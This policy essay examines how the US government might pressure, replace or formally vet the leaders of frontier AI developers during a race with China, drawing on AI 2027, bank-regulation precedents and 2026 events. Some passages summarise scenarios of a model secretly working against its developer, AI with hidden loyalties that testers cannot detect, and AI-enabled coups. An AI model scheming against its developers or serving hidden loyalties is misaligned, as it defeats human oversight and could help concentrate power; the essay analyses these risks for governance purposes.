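In an AI race, developers, or the states behind them, each try to reach some level of capability first because they expect to lose something important by coming second. American developers race each other for customers and investors. Many officials in Washington also think the United States is racing China and that the winner could gain a lasting military advantage. A developer's lead is the time its closest rival would need to match its current capabilities.

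In a race, a government that suspends a company's work may reduce the country's lead, and the company's leader will quickly point this out. Officials also have more reason to care who runs the leading developer if they think it will soon control something like a weapon.

### Forecasts of state control

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. One of his reasons was that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, "should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

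Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought a single government project was unlikely. They used "soft nationalisation" to mean the government gradually gaining control of private developers through many separate policies, without taking full ownership. The possible steps they list include the government approving executives or appointing them directly. As a precedent, they cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008.

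Cheng and Katzke also wrote illustrative scenarios. In one, American spies learn in 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in drone swarms, and the US government puts representatives on AI developers' boards. The government fully takes over a company only in a scenario set in 2035, in which a biotech start-up's AI can design viruses to target particular ethnic groups.

One reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles to taking over AI developers. The authors replied that controlling AI is different from owning it, and that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

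So far, events in 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. Officials have used contracts, an export order and phone calls, and in October President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June, judged that soft nationalisation was already under way and that outright seizure remained an option in a crisis. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and the merger by contract he described would look a lot like soft nationalisation.

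*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour forecasting workshop held in 2025. The participants' central estimate was a 34% chance that a US government project would be first to build AI of a specified, very advanced level, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. If such a project did come first, they put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it at 46%. Together, these estimates imply about a 16% chance that a US government project would come first and be under military or intelligence control. The interval is wide, so these figures are best read as informed opinion.

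*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed story of an AI race. In it, a fictional American developer called OpenBrain stays about two months ahead of a Chinese one called DeepCent. The authors do not endorse many of their characters' choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation that assumes the government follows the authors' advice. *AI 2027* is useful for seeing how several levers might work together, though neither scenario is evidence of what real officials would do.

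### What an 18-day order does to a 90-day lead

Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer from earlier sections, is 90 days ahead of a foreign rival, and both normally progress at the same speed. The government then issues an order that lasts 18 days, the same length of time that Anthropic's Fable 5 was under export controls in June 2026. If all of Northlight's work stops, its lead shrinks by a fifth, to 72 days.

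If only some of the research stops, the loss is 18 days multiplied by the fraction that stops. The table also shows what happens if researchers are shut out or leave.

| What happens at Northlight | Days of lead lost | Days of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| All work stops for 18 days | 18 | 72 |
| Only sales stop | 0 | 90 |
| Sales stop, and the lost income slows research by 10% for 18 days | 1.8 | 88.2 |
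| Foreign staff, who do 40% of the research, cannot work for 18 days | 7.2 | 82.8 |
| The same, but AI does half of all the research | 3.6 | 86.4 |
| All work stops for 18 days, then research runs 10% slower for the rest of the year because staff have left | 52.7 | 37.3 |
| The same, and the rival hires those staff and speeds up by 10% | 87.4 | 2.6 |

The June order was closer to a ban on sales than to a complete halt, although Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the two newest models for about two weeks.

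The last two rows matter most. The suspension itself sets Northlight back 18 days, while permanently losing a tenth of its research capacity sets it back almost twice as far by the end of the year. If the rival gains that capacity, Northlight's lead nearly disappears. These figures assume that every researcher contributes equally and that nobody can replace those who leave, so they probably overstate the effect of ordinary departures, but they could understate the effect of losing the few people who plan the most important experiments.

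The starting lead matters too. With the two-month lead in *AI 2027*, an 18-day halt would cost 30% of it.

### Speeding up a cautious developer

Suppose Northlight's chief executive, Mara Voss, won't train a larger model until her safety team understands the current one, and defence officials fear that the rival will catch up. They could threaten Northlight's contracts or use the Defense Production Act, as the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to do with Anthropic.

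Officials could also help a more willing competitor. In *AI 2027*, the White House plans to seize the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The president carries out a version of this plan in one of the story's two endings. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* objects that the leading company would benefit from having the government liquidate its competitors. Officials could just as easily use the same power against a cautious leader, by moving Northlight's computers to a company whose chief executive had promised to go faster.

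Voss could formally comply and keep testing, because outsiders can hardly tell a necessary safety test from one meant to stall. Northlight's board might prefer to replace her before the company lost its computers.

Staff could limit what a successor could do, even one willing to cooperate with the government. After OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, Sam Altman and two colleagues tried to calm worried employees, according to The Information. OpenAI also changed the contract to rule out domestic surveillance using commercially obtained data.

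The plan would fail if too many researchers left with Voss. Losing a tenth of Northlight's research capacity for a year would set it back about 36 days. If Voss had wanted only a month for her tests, the officials would have delayed Northlight more by removing her than by letting her run them.

### Restraining a reckless one

Now suppose Voss is the one in a hurry, and officials think her next model is dangerous. They could restrict its release with an export order, which Emil Michael of the White House's AI task force has said can keep developers in line. But the order wouldn't stop research inside the company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months and uses them to build better ones. To limit that kind of work, officials would first have to know what Northlight was training, which is why the Cairo Review expects governments to make developers share information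 before making them seek permission.

Voss's best defence would be to point to the race. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against the company, and ask a committee of executives and officials to stop using the model. Other staff reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training that would let work continue at nearly full speed.

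Northlight's staff might side with the government. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In June, Anthropic itself had called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (Transformer, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

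Replacing Voss would probably achieve little, because her successor would face the same investors and competitors. If officials held back Northlight alone, another American developer would take the lead. If they held back every American developer, they would worry about China. Cheng and Katzke predicted that the US government would not slow development without an international agreement that included its adversaries. The order against Anthropic doesn't contradict their prediction, since it stopped sales but not training.

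A plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026) is meant to solve this by having the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Officials would then have much less reason to replace a reckless leader, because the leader could no longer say that a foreign rival was about to win.

### Removing a suspected intelligence risk

Officials might instead believe that a foreign intelligence service had recruited or compromised a leader. They could deny the person a security clearance, refuse a deemed-export licence if the person were a foreign national, or privately warn the board, which could not check the classified evidence behind the warning.

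Foreign spying is a serious threat to developers, but it is uncertain how far spies have already infiltrated them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party). That assertion is about whole companies, so it does not help a board decide whether a particular executive is disloyal.

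*AI 2027* shows how a search for spies could go wrong. OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon gives everyone who works on its models two months to get a clearance. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their influence. But one spy, who is not Chinese, keeps sending secrets to Beijing and is caught only later, when the government wiretaps employees.

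The plan would therefore fail if officials relied on nationality or opinion instead of evidence. Foreign colleagues of a dismissed leader might fear being dismissed next, and rivals could offer them jobs. After the June order, Lambert (2026) argued in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that the United States would have no domestic AI industry if foreign nationals could not build frontier systems there. That is an exaggeration, since many leading researchers are American citizens, but the table shows how damaging even a partial loss could be.

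Officials might then try to stop researchers from leaving. In another of Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia offer salaries of tens of millions of dollars, and the US government bars key researchers from working for foreign organisations or travelling to certain countries. China already restricts some of its researchers' travel. Similar restrictions in the United States would protect secrets, but they would also make foreigners more hesitant to take jobs there.

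A dismissed leader would still know the company's secrets, so removal makes most sense when the person still has important secrets to learn.

### Installing a loyal leader

A president might also want someone loyal in charge of a developer, regardless of its pace or security. In *AI 2027*, the public learns in October 2027 that OpenBrain's model may be out of control. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests from employees. Instead, it puts officials on a joint committee with the company's executives.

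A real president would find this hardest at SpaceX, where no one can dismiss Elon Musk without his consent, and easiest at a developer that needed a rescue or a share of scarce computing power.

The protest in *AI 2027* works because OpenBrain still needs its staff, though less each month. By June 2027 in the story, its research would slow by only half if all its human staff quit. If AI does take over research this way, threatening to walk out, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, will become less effective, and a president who backed down over one protest might not back down over the next.

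Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing power has always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and civil servants, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could replace those helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* highlights three risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that testers cannot find, and a small group having sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. It considers possible coup attempts by heads of state, military officials and heads of AI companies.

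Who leads a developer matters in all three cases. A chief executive installed by the president could have engineers train models to obey the president, or could give the president's staff capabilities that Congress and the courts lacked. But an independent chief executive could misuse the same powers for personal gain. Aschenbrenner cites this danger as a reason for government control, arguing that a company head whose research was mostly automated might not need employees' help to overthrow the government.

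Both dangers come from one person having unchecked control. The committee in the slower ending of *AI 2027* has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve changes to the document that sets out how the AI should behave, and each can read every member's conversations with the AI. This makes a secret plot by one member harder but does not stop the members from acting together. *AI 2027*'s own summary says this ending gives a small group "power over the fate of humanity".

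A plan to install a loyal leader could go wrong in two ways. The board or staff might refuse, as OpenBrain's staff do, or the plan might succeed and leave a president with powers that a later court or election could not take back.

### Does a race justify choosing the leader?

The best argument for intervention is that the public has no say over people whose decisions could affect everyone. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and a military chain of command more than AI companies' special boards, which he says failed when first tested. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for public control because they think commercial incentives corrupted companies founded to protect the public, and that a government owner could align the companies' models with democratic values.

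When a foreign state steals the weights of a company's model, the company suffers only part of the harm. If a customer uses the model to make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on others. The company's leaders therefore have too little reason to spend money on security or to delay a release.

These arguments support government power over security, testing and release much more strongly than power over who leads a developer. If officials can inspect a dangerous model and stop its release, they can prevent most of the harm whoever is in charge. The argument for removing a leader is stronger when that person is hiding the model from inspectors or is personally the security risk. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* adds that governments have relied on privately made steel, explosives and electricity for military power without taking over those industries. This comparison is less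 reassuring in an AI race, because governments may believe a 90-day lead would be decisive, which none ever believed about electricity.

Officials could use these levers to retaliate against a developer. A federal judge found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lambert thought the June order had a legitimate security concern behind it, but that hostility to Anthropic had influenced the response. A race makes such cases harder to judge, because officials can describe almost any disagreement as a threat to the country's lead.

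Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, worries about concentrated power, and especially that security agencies are taking over the testing of frontier models from civilian bodies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Those agencies are also large customers for the models, so they would be judging products they wanted to use. Ball had just joined OpenAI, which may benefit from lighter oversight, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

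Intervention could also silence people who warn the public. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about the dangerous model only because an insider leaks a memo. Five months earlier, OpenBrain had pushed out people sympathetic to AI safety, partly for fear that they would leak information. A leader who owed the job to the president would have even more reason to get rid of such people.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protecting whistleblowers and giving staff formal ways to dissent inside a government project. That would help, but the staff would be complaining to the same government that wanted the project to go faster. If there were several private developers with independent leaders, a worried researcher could at least move to another one and speak out from there.

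### How Beijing might read a new chief executive

If the US government forced out the head of a leading American developer, Chinese officials would have to guess why. They might think it was preparing to use the developer's AI for military purposes, especially if a general or an intelligence official took over. They might think the removal was the result of a political quarrel, which gave Chinese companies a chance to catch up and hire unhappy researchers. Or they might conclude that the government had removed someone who wanted to slow down.

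The first reading seems most likely. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts treat Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security. They also point to the Anthropic engineers who work inside the National Security Agency. A forced change of leader would fit what they already believe.

Beijing might then tighten its hold on its own developers. According to the Cairo Review, evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold is one of the events that could lead China to take harder measures, probably starting with stricter licensing and direct instructions to companies. American officials could take those measures as proof that China's laboratories were part of its military effort, and respond in turn. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues more broadly that describing AI as a national security contest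 helps create that dangerous contest.

A removal meant to slow a reckless developer would be the easiest kind for Beijing to misread, because Chinese officials could see that the company had a new chief executive but not whether it had stopped training its next model. To convince them that training had stopped, Washington would probably have to let inspectors check, which it could do without replacing anyone.

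## Could governments vet AI leaders under fixed rules?

American officials have mostly pressured AI leaders using laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports. Those laws don't define what makes someone unfit to run a developer, so officials rarely have to explain why a particular person should leave. Bank regulators can reject or remove a chief executive, but they must follow published criteria and explain their decision, and the executive can appeal.

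### How regulators approve and remove bankers

In the United States, a troubled bank must tell its regulator before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the regulator can block the appointment under section 1831i, printed in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. A regulator can also remove someone who already has a post at an insured bank under a separate provision, section 1818(e), which the Federal Reserve publishes in its collection of banking rules.

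Britain vets leaders at healthy firms too. Its Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis had damaged confidence in regulators. Financial firms must get approval before they fill their top posts, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

| | US approval at troubled banks | US removal | UK approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Competence, experience, character and integrity | Misconduct that caused harm or personal gain, and that was dishonest or showed disregard for the bank's safety | Fitness and propriety, which includes honesty, competence and sound personal finances |
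| Evidence | Work and financial history, fingerprints, tax and background checks | Facts stated in a notice and established at a hearing | Criminal-record checks and references from past employers |
| Time limit | 90 days | A hearing 30 to 60 days after the notice | Three months |
| Appeal | Within 15 days, to the regulator | To a federal appeals court | To an independent tribunal |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. According to the OCC's *Changes in Directors and Senior Executive Officers* (2019), a bank counts as troubled if it has one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale, is under a formal enforcement order, or has received a written warning that it is troubled. The approval rule covers the chief executive, other top officers and anyone else the OCC identifies as having significant influence over major policy, whatever their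 title.

"Character" is a vague term, but most of the OCC's examples are concrete, such as mismanaging another bank, profiting improperly from insider deals, and filing a misleading application. The OCC has to explain a refusal in writing, although it can keep an outside informant's name secret. If it misses the 90-day deadline, the candidate can start work.

An official who had no part in the refusal hears the appeal, normally within 45 days. A candidate could therefore wait 150 days to win. The Federal Reserve allows itself 60 days for similar appeals and can choose whether to hold an informal hearing, according to eCFR's *Standards for review*. Section 1831i provides no special route to court, so a candidate who lost would have to sue under the general law on agency decisions.

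Removing a banker requires more proof. The regulator must show that the person broke a rule, ran the bank unsafely or breached a duty to it. It must also show that this harmed the bank, endangered depositors' interests or benefited the person. Finally, it must show that the person was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A banker who made one honest mistake would probably keep their job under this test. In an emergency the regulator can suspend someone immediately, and the person then has 10 days to ask a federal court to lift the suspension.

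A removed banker cannot work at any other insured bank without regulators' consent, or vote for a bank's directors. A similar voting ban would matter a great deal at SpaceX, where Elon Musk could otherwise use his votes to install an ally.

British regulators decide quickly. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two that run the regime, says it decided 99.7% of recent applications within three months and 94.7% within two. Firms can also fill a sudden vacancy with a stand-in before approval. Since April 2026 they have had 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides, according to Chambers.

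### What the White House has arranged for AI

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities serious enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of models, and it sets no rules for who may lead a developer.

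Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. It probably doesn't cover leaders, because the order called for a way to review models, but outsiders cannot check this.

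The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to addressing leadership. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

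On 3 December the six companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

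The board committee is the only part of these arrangements that affects a leadership post. It gives some directors a new job, but the accord doesn't let officials approve those directors. At SpaceX, Musk would in effect choose the people who oversee him.

The auditors could matter more in the long run, because their reports would be evidence of how a leader treats safety. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Even if Congress codified them, the government would have no say over who leads a developer.

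### What a law on AI leaders would have to settle

Vetting the leaders of American AI developers would need an act of Congress, because those developers need no licence to operate. A bank, by contrast, needs a government charter, which gives regulators a basis for setting conditions on its leaders.

The law would have to list the posts it covers. The OCC looks at influence instead of titles, and that approach suits AI developers, where a chief scientist may have more influence than a finance chief. A sensible list would include the chief executive, the head of security, anyone who can approve a model's release or have its weights copied, and the members of the new board committees. It should also include people who choose directors, such as Anthropic's trustees and SpaceX's controlling shareholder.

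The grounds for rejecting a leader should be narrower than in banking, since a hostile official could accuse almost any outspoken founder of bad character. Better grounds would be lying about safety to a board, an auditor or the government, deliberately ignoring a security duty, a conviction for a relevant crime, or a risky foreign tie that the person won't give up. Dario Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms would meet none of these grounds, though Zhang Xuezheng's control of a Chinese supplier to Nexperia might have met the last.

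An agency that buys a developer's models or licenses its exports should not vet the developer's leaders, because it could trade its approval for something else. That rules out the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. It also rules out the White House task force, because one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. A commission with members from both parties and fixed terms would be safer, though not fully independent, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several such bodies while they challenged their dismissals in court.

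A long review could hurt a developer as much as a refusal. An OCC review can take 150 days, which is longer than the 90-day lead in the earlier example of an AI race. Forty-five days should be enough for so few posts, and if the commission missed that deadline, the nominee should count as approved. Nominees could start work during the review unless the commission showed an urgent danger.

To protect dissent, the law should bar the commission from considering a nominee's criticism of the government, political donations, opinions on how fast AI should advance, or refusal to sell to a government agency. It should also require the commission to publish any message it receives from other officials about a nominee. Employees should be able to testify in confidence, because they are the most likely to know that a nominee has hidden a safety problem.

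Judges rarely second-guess security clearance decisions, but the Supreme Court left Congress free to change that. A vetting law could require judges to decide, perhaps within 30 days, whether the evidence supports refusing a nominee. If some of the evidence were classified, a lawyer with a clearance could challenge it for the nominee, who still wouldn't see all of it.

### Ruth Calder's nomination

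Suppose Northlight, the fictional developer from earlier sections, falls under this law and wants its head of research, Ruth Calder, to succeed Mara Voss as chief executive. Calder has told a newspaper that the defence ministry's plans for Northlight's models are reckless. She owes $2 million to a foreign investment firm. At her last company, she told the board that a model had passed a security test when the test had not been run.

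Northlight applies on 1 March, and Calder starts work the same day. The commission has until 15 April to decide. It must ignore the interview, however angry the defence minister is. It can approve her on condition that she repays the loan or moves it to a domestic bank within 60 days.

The false report is harder to judge. If emails show that an engineer had told Calder the test was done, and that she corrected the record when she learned the truth, she made a mistake and the commission should approve her. If they show that she knew the report was false, the commission can refuse her for lying to a board about safety. She would then have 15 days to go to court and the judge would have 30 days to rule, so the case would end by 30 May, 90 days after Northlight applied.

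The minister might still persuade the commission to refuse Calder because of the interview and give the loan as the official reason. But if the commission had to publish its decisions, Calder's lawyers could look for an earlier nominee with a similar loan whom it had approved. They would have no such comparison if the minister had phoned Northlight's chair instead.

### Capture, expertise and large firms

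A president could fill the commission with allies, or the industry could slowly weaken it. Britain's government now wants to halve the burden of its regime and let firms fill some senior posts without prior approval. It has put a bill before Parliament that includes changes to the regime, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*. A critic quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* called the weakening of the regime an example of how reforms made after the 2008 crisis are being dismantled.

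The best reply is that narrow grounds and written reasons make abuse easier to prove. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic partly because officials had put their complaints about its public criticism in writing. Congress could also copy only the power to remove bankers, which requires meeting a demanding test and so would be hard to use against someone who was merely unpopular. The commission could then act only after misconduct, which might be too late if a leader had already released a dangerous model. Removal alone still seems safer to start with, because a captured commission could do far more damage if it could veto every appointment.

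Governments would also struggle to find qualified vetters, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to judge its leaders, and developers can pay those people far more than a government can. Vetting could put off good candidates too. British firms told the government that its rules on personal accountability deter recruits from abroad, particularly Americans.

A commission would need to know whether Calder had lied about a test, which investigators can establish from emails and an auditor's report. It wouldn't need to judge her technical ability, because Northlight's board could do that. Congress should also leave out one of the OCC's grounds, too little experience in a comparable job, since hardly anyone has run a frontier developer before.

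Large developers can also absorb the cost of rules more easily. A bank that fails to give notice of an appointment can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A penalty of that size would take nearly all the revenue of Northlight, which earns about $1.1 million a day, but would have taken less than 2% of Anthropic's in early 2026. Access to officials can favour large companies too. The White House, for example, left most smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the review framework.

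Congress could largely solve this by publishing the rules, exempting developers below a stated level of computing power, and setting penalties as a share of revenue. A small company with an unusually dangerous model might then escape vetting, so the commission would need a way to require vetting for such a company. It would have to give reasons, which the company could challenge.

### Would officials stop making phone calls?

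The most serious danger is that officials would use the new power in addition to their old ones. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market with an export order. A vetting law would not automatically stop an official from hinting that a contract depended on who became chief executive.

Formal appeals don't necessarily replace private bargaining either. The OCC noted that banks seldom appeal its supervisory decisions, and suggested that they might fear damaging their relationship with it, find the process unfair or settle disputes informally, according to WBK's *OCC Proposes Rule Regarding Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*. A developer that needed the commission's goodwill for its next nominee might drop Calder after a quiet warning, which would leave no refusal for a court to review.

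The best answer is to make the commission the only lawful way for the government to influence who leads a developer. Congress could forbid other agencies to tie a contract, licence or investment approval to a change of leader, except under existing rules such as those for clearances and foreign ownership. It could also let the company or the nominee sue over a violation, and require officials to record their conversations with directors about appointments. A president could still praise or criticise a candidate, and some threats would leave no evidence. But directors who received a threat could cite a law against it, which Intel's directors could not do when Trump demanded Lip-Bu Tan's resignation. Without this ban, the commission would give officials one more way to punish a leader they disliked, and developers would probably be better off with no commission.
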